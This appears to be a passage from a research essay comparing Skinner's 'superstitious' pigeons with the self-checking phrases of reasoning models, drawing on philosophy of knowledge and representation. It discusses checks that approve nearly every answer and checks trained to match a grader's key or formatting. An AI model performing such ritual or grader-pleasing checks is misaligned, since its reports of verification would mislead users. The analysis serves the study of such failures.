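The best-known case of a habit built by accidental reward is in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. He kept pigeons at 75% of their normal weight and put them in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

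Skinner argued that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food arrives. That makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit further. One bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food had stopped. Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its movement and the food. On this account of training, a reasoning model learns to write "let me double-check" because the phrase happened to come before right answers, just as the bird's hop happened to come before food.

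Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study with much more detailed records, logging 16 kinds of behaviour. Four of their pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Just after food, when no more was due, the birds turned in circles, flapped or paced (*interim activities*). Later in the interval, each bird began a *terminal response*, which usually continued until the food came.

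In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, the behaviour that most often coincided with food. Skinner's account predicts that whatever a bird is doing when food arrives will grow stronger, but pecking at the wall around the opening abruptly replaced this behaviour. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked before. The account also predicts that different birds will settle on different movements, but all four ended up pecking, which is how pigeons eat.

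Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the situation and the animal's nature determine which behaviours appear, and that reward then eliminates some of them. They admitted that anticipation of food doesn't explain every case, since one bird kept a different terminal response until the schedule changed.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still listed accidental reward and an account drawn from Staddon and Simmelhag as the two main explanations. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner remained "quite sure" of his observation and said he had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. But Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's report omits the number of sessions and how closely each response coincided with food, both of which are needed to test his explanation.

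#### Where the comparison with training holds

Staddon and Simmelhag's reanalysis fits reasoning models better than Skinner's account does. Liu and colleagues found that base models already wrote "wait" or "double-check" before any reinforcement learning. Reward therefore acted on something the models already did when working through a problem, as it did with the pigeons' pecking, rather than on a random string of words.

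The comparison with Skinner's superstitious pigeons fails because their food came regardless of what they did, while a model's reward depends on its answer, which a check can change. If a model were rewarded on Skinner's schedule, it would learn nothing under GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of responses and gives them all an advantage of zero when their rewards are equal. The pigeons had no such comparison to show them that food would have come without the hop.

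Chance can still favour a useless phrase in one group of eight responses, but such coincidences should mostly cancel out over thousands of groups. For a phrase to become lastingly more common, it needs a steady association with success. An idle check that becomes more common in this way is therefore probably associated with something that does contribute to success, even if the check itself does not.

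The pigeon's hop faded once the food stopped, but a released model's parameters stay fixed unless someone trains it again, so a useless check can continue indefinitely.

#### A superstitious animal may still know better

An animal that behaves superstitiously may still be able to tell whether its own action caused an event. Killeen tested this in 1978. A pigeon pecked at a lit key, which went dark either because of a peck or on its own. The bird then reported which had happened by choosing one of two side keys. The birds were right in 80–90% of trials, but they also favoured whichever report earned more food.

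Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, ran a similar experiment with six pigeons and varied the event. The birds were best at judging whether they had caused the light to go out and worst at judging whether they had caused food to arrive. They did not generally favour reporting that they had caused the event. Gomes-Ng and colleagues conclude that an animal may behave as if it controlled an event because something biases it to do so, rather than because it can't tell whether it did.

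A model that approves almost everything may be unable to recognise its errors, or it may have information about them but a strong bias toward approval. The small transformers trained on multiplication moved toward such a bias when reinforcement learning made them more lenient. A bias should be easier to correct than an inability, because the developer only has to make the model output "wrong" more readily.

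### What if the answer had been wrong?

The origin of a check doesn't settle whether it works. A better question is what the check would have done if the answer had been wrong. In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick made a question of this kind part of his theory of knowledge. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person S knows P by a method M only if

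$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(P)$$

Philosophers call this the *sensitivity* condition: if P were false, S would not believe P by method M. To apply it, we imagine the situation most like the actual one in which P is false. Becker and Black describe the underlying idea as the ability to tell the case where P is true from the case where it isn't. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time fails the condition, since it would show the same time an hour later.

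For a check, P is "the candidate answer is right", the method is the check, and approval replaces belief. The check meets the condition if it would not have approved the answer had the answer been wrong.

Mathematical truths create a difficulty here because they cannot be false. For example, the multiples of 3 up to 20 add up to 63 in every possible situation. The problem is familiar, and *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* presents its analysis as one designed to allow for knowledge of necessary truths. For a model's checks, a simple solution is to make P a claim about what the model wrote, since the model could have written a different number.

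The most similar situation is then one where the model made a likely mistake, such as overlooking 18. A check that adds up the same incomplete list is insensitive to that mistake, though it may be perfectly sensitive to a slip in the addition. A check that goes back to the question and counts the multiples again would catch the missing 18. Sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of error, and experiments that plant errors are most informative when those errors resemble the model's own.

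A detection rate is the statistical counterpart of sensitivity, averaged over many errors. A high detection rate isn't enough on its own, because a check that rejects every answer catches every error. Nozick's theory excludes such a check with a further condition. *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (Oxford Bibliographies, 2020) states it as the requirement that if P were true, S would believe P. For a check, this means a low false-alarm rate, so that it rarely rejects correct answers.

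These conditions don't depend on why a check started, so a check that starts out of habit can still be sensitive to errors. The terminal agents studied by Luo and colleagues checked nearly every solution, and their checks exposed 61% of the wrong ones.

A model could also begin a check because of well-founded doubt, then repeat its earlier calculation step for step and approve the same mistake. Boppana and colleagues observed shifts in belief around turning points. These shifts are evidence about when models reconsider, but they don't show that a different answer would have led to a different verdict.

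### Error that the system itself can detect

Someone with an answer key can assess sensitivity from outside the system. The philosopher Mark Bickhard sets a stricter condition in *Interaction and Representation*, arguing that a system represents something only if its representation can be wrong in a way the system itself can detect. An error that only an observer can see can't guide what the system does next or help it learn. In a later paper he adds that the detection may be fallible and occasional, so a check would not have to catch every error.

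His own model starts from action. A frog that sees a fly has, in effect, an indication that flicking its tongue will lead to a certain internal state, such as the one that follows eating. If the frog flicks its tongue at a pebble, it doesn't enter that state. The frog can detect this failure internally, without an independent view of the pebble, and the failure can influence what it does next.

What would count as such a failure in a reasoning model? There are at least three possible standards.

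**Flagging a mismatch** is the weakest standard. For example, a model writes 63, adds the numbers again, gets 45 and writes that the results disagree. Bielecka's coherence-based account of system-detectable error comes closest to this standard, and a Polish paper, *Normatywne mechanizmy reprezentacyjne a koherencyjna koncepcja błędu reprezentacyjnego* (2020), defends that account. The standard's weakness is that comparing representations only with each other is circular, a point Bickhard takes from an old sceptical argument. Two calculations based on the same misreading of the question can agree and still be wrong. The circularity matters less when the calculations are independent, and an agent that runs a program and gets an error message it did not write is no longer comparing only its own representations.

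**Changing course because of the mismatch** is closer to what Bickhard requires, which is that the failure can influence further processing. If a model writes "these don't match" and then submits 63 anyway, the remark is correct but doesn't affect the answer. In the small transformers, the model wrote the verdict, but a fixed program discarded the rejected step. The error guided the model and program together, but whether it guided the model alone is debatable.

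The strongest standard requires a system to have **something at stake**. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) explains success and failure in terms of systems that have to keep themselves going. A candle flame helps keep itself burning by drawing in oxygen and melting its wax. A bacterium goes further, because it can switch between swimming and tumbling depending on whether it is moving toward more sugar. A process serves a function for such a system if it helps the system continue, and fails by the system's own standard if it doesn't.

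A trained model doesn't keep itself going in this way. Its parameters are stored unchanged on a disk, and the computer that runs it depends on outside power, which the checks in a trace do nothing to maintain. A developer may withdraw a model that makes too many mistakes, but then the model's continued use depends on the developer's decision.

By this standard, no check in a reasoning trace would count as error detection for the model, however accurate it was. That may be the right conclusion about whether anything matters to a model. But the standard is a poor way to identify ritual verification, because it rejects a check that catches every error along with one that approves everything. For that purpose, it is enough that a check's verdict depends on whether there is an error and changes what the model does.

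Bickhard might not count even this as error detection. He argued that neural networks trained to classify inputs can't detect their own errors, because they don't take their outputs to be about anything. Unlike those networks, which stop once they have classified an input, a reasoning model reads its own output back and can produce a second result that conflicts with the first. This answers part of his objection, but it is still an open question whether the model takes "63" to be about the multiples of 3.

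### Can a history of reward give a check its function?

Some philosophers would say that a history of reward is what makes something a check, rather than a reason to doubt that it is one. According to *teleosemantics*, the content of a mental state depends on biological functions. Its proponents usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection "or by some other similar process", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* gives the example of the human heart, which has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, and that explains why we have hearts.

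Ruth Millikan's theory relies mainly on evolution, while Fred Dretske's relies on learning, which is closer to the case of a trained model. In Dretske's account, an internal state comes to control a behaviour because the state indicates a condition on which the behaviour's success depends. Suppose a certain pattern of activations tends to occur when a model's reasoning contains an error. Revising the reasoning in those cases makes reward more likely, so training strengthens the link between the pattern and writing "wait, that's wrong". The pattern would then have acquired, through reward, the function of indicating an error.

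This reply depends on Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, because only selection *for* confers a function. Exposing errors is the pattern's function if training strengthened it because it helped to expose them, but not if training favored longer responses and the pattern merely accompanied them.

Something with a function can also fail to perform it. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a check that training selected for catching errors may now approve everything, perhaps because it can't detect the kinds of errors the model still makes. That check would be a broken detector. Another model's check might behave the same way but never have been a detector, because training didn't select it for catching errors. The current detection rate alone can't distinguish the two, and the difference matters little to a user who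 needs the error caught.

Bickhard objects that a system's history, as such, can't affect the system in the present. He borrows Millikan's example of a lion that comes into existence by accident and is molecule-for-molecule identical to a lion in the zoo. On the historical view, its heart has no function, although it pumps just as well. Distillation raises a milder version of the problem, because it trains the student to predict text, not to catch errors. If the student's checks catch as many errors as the teacher's, it seems odd to deny that they detect errors. A defender of the historical view could answer that the function passes from teacher to student along with the copied behaviour, much as a heart's function comes from ancestral hearts.

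#### Whose standard of correctness?

A different objection is that the trainer sets the standard for what counts as an error. The reward comes from an answer key that the model never sees. If the key listed 45, training would reinforce checks that reject 63 and approve 45. So the checks seem to detect departures from what the trainer wants, which the trainer calls errors.

The objection is right that the reward comes from the trainer, but this doesn't show that the model can't detect real errors. A frog can detect food without choosing what counts as food. Similarly, 63 is the correct sum whether or not the trainer rewards it. A model that learned to add from a reliable answer key can find mistakes in problems that no key covers, and even in the trainer's own key. If its checks kept approving a wrong entry just because the key contained it, that would be good evidence that training had selected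 for agreement with the key.

With a perfect answer key, "wrong" and "different from the key" coincide throughout training, just as "small" and "green" coincide in the toy example. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories, since a history of selection may not determine which of several functions a mechanism has. The ambiguity has practical effects in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's corrections in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* were about formatting, and much of the apparent gain from Ringel and colleagues' learned token also came from formatting. Checks like these may well reliably detect answers that the grader would reject, whether or not those answers are wrong.
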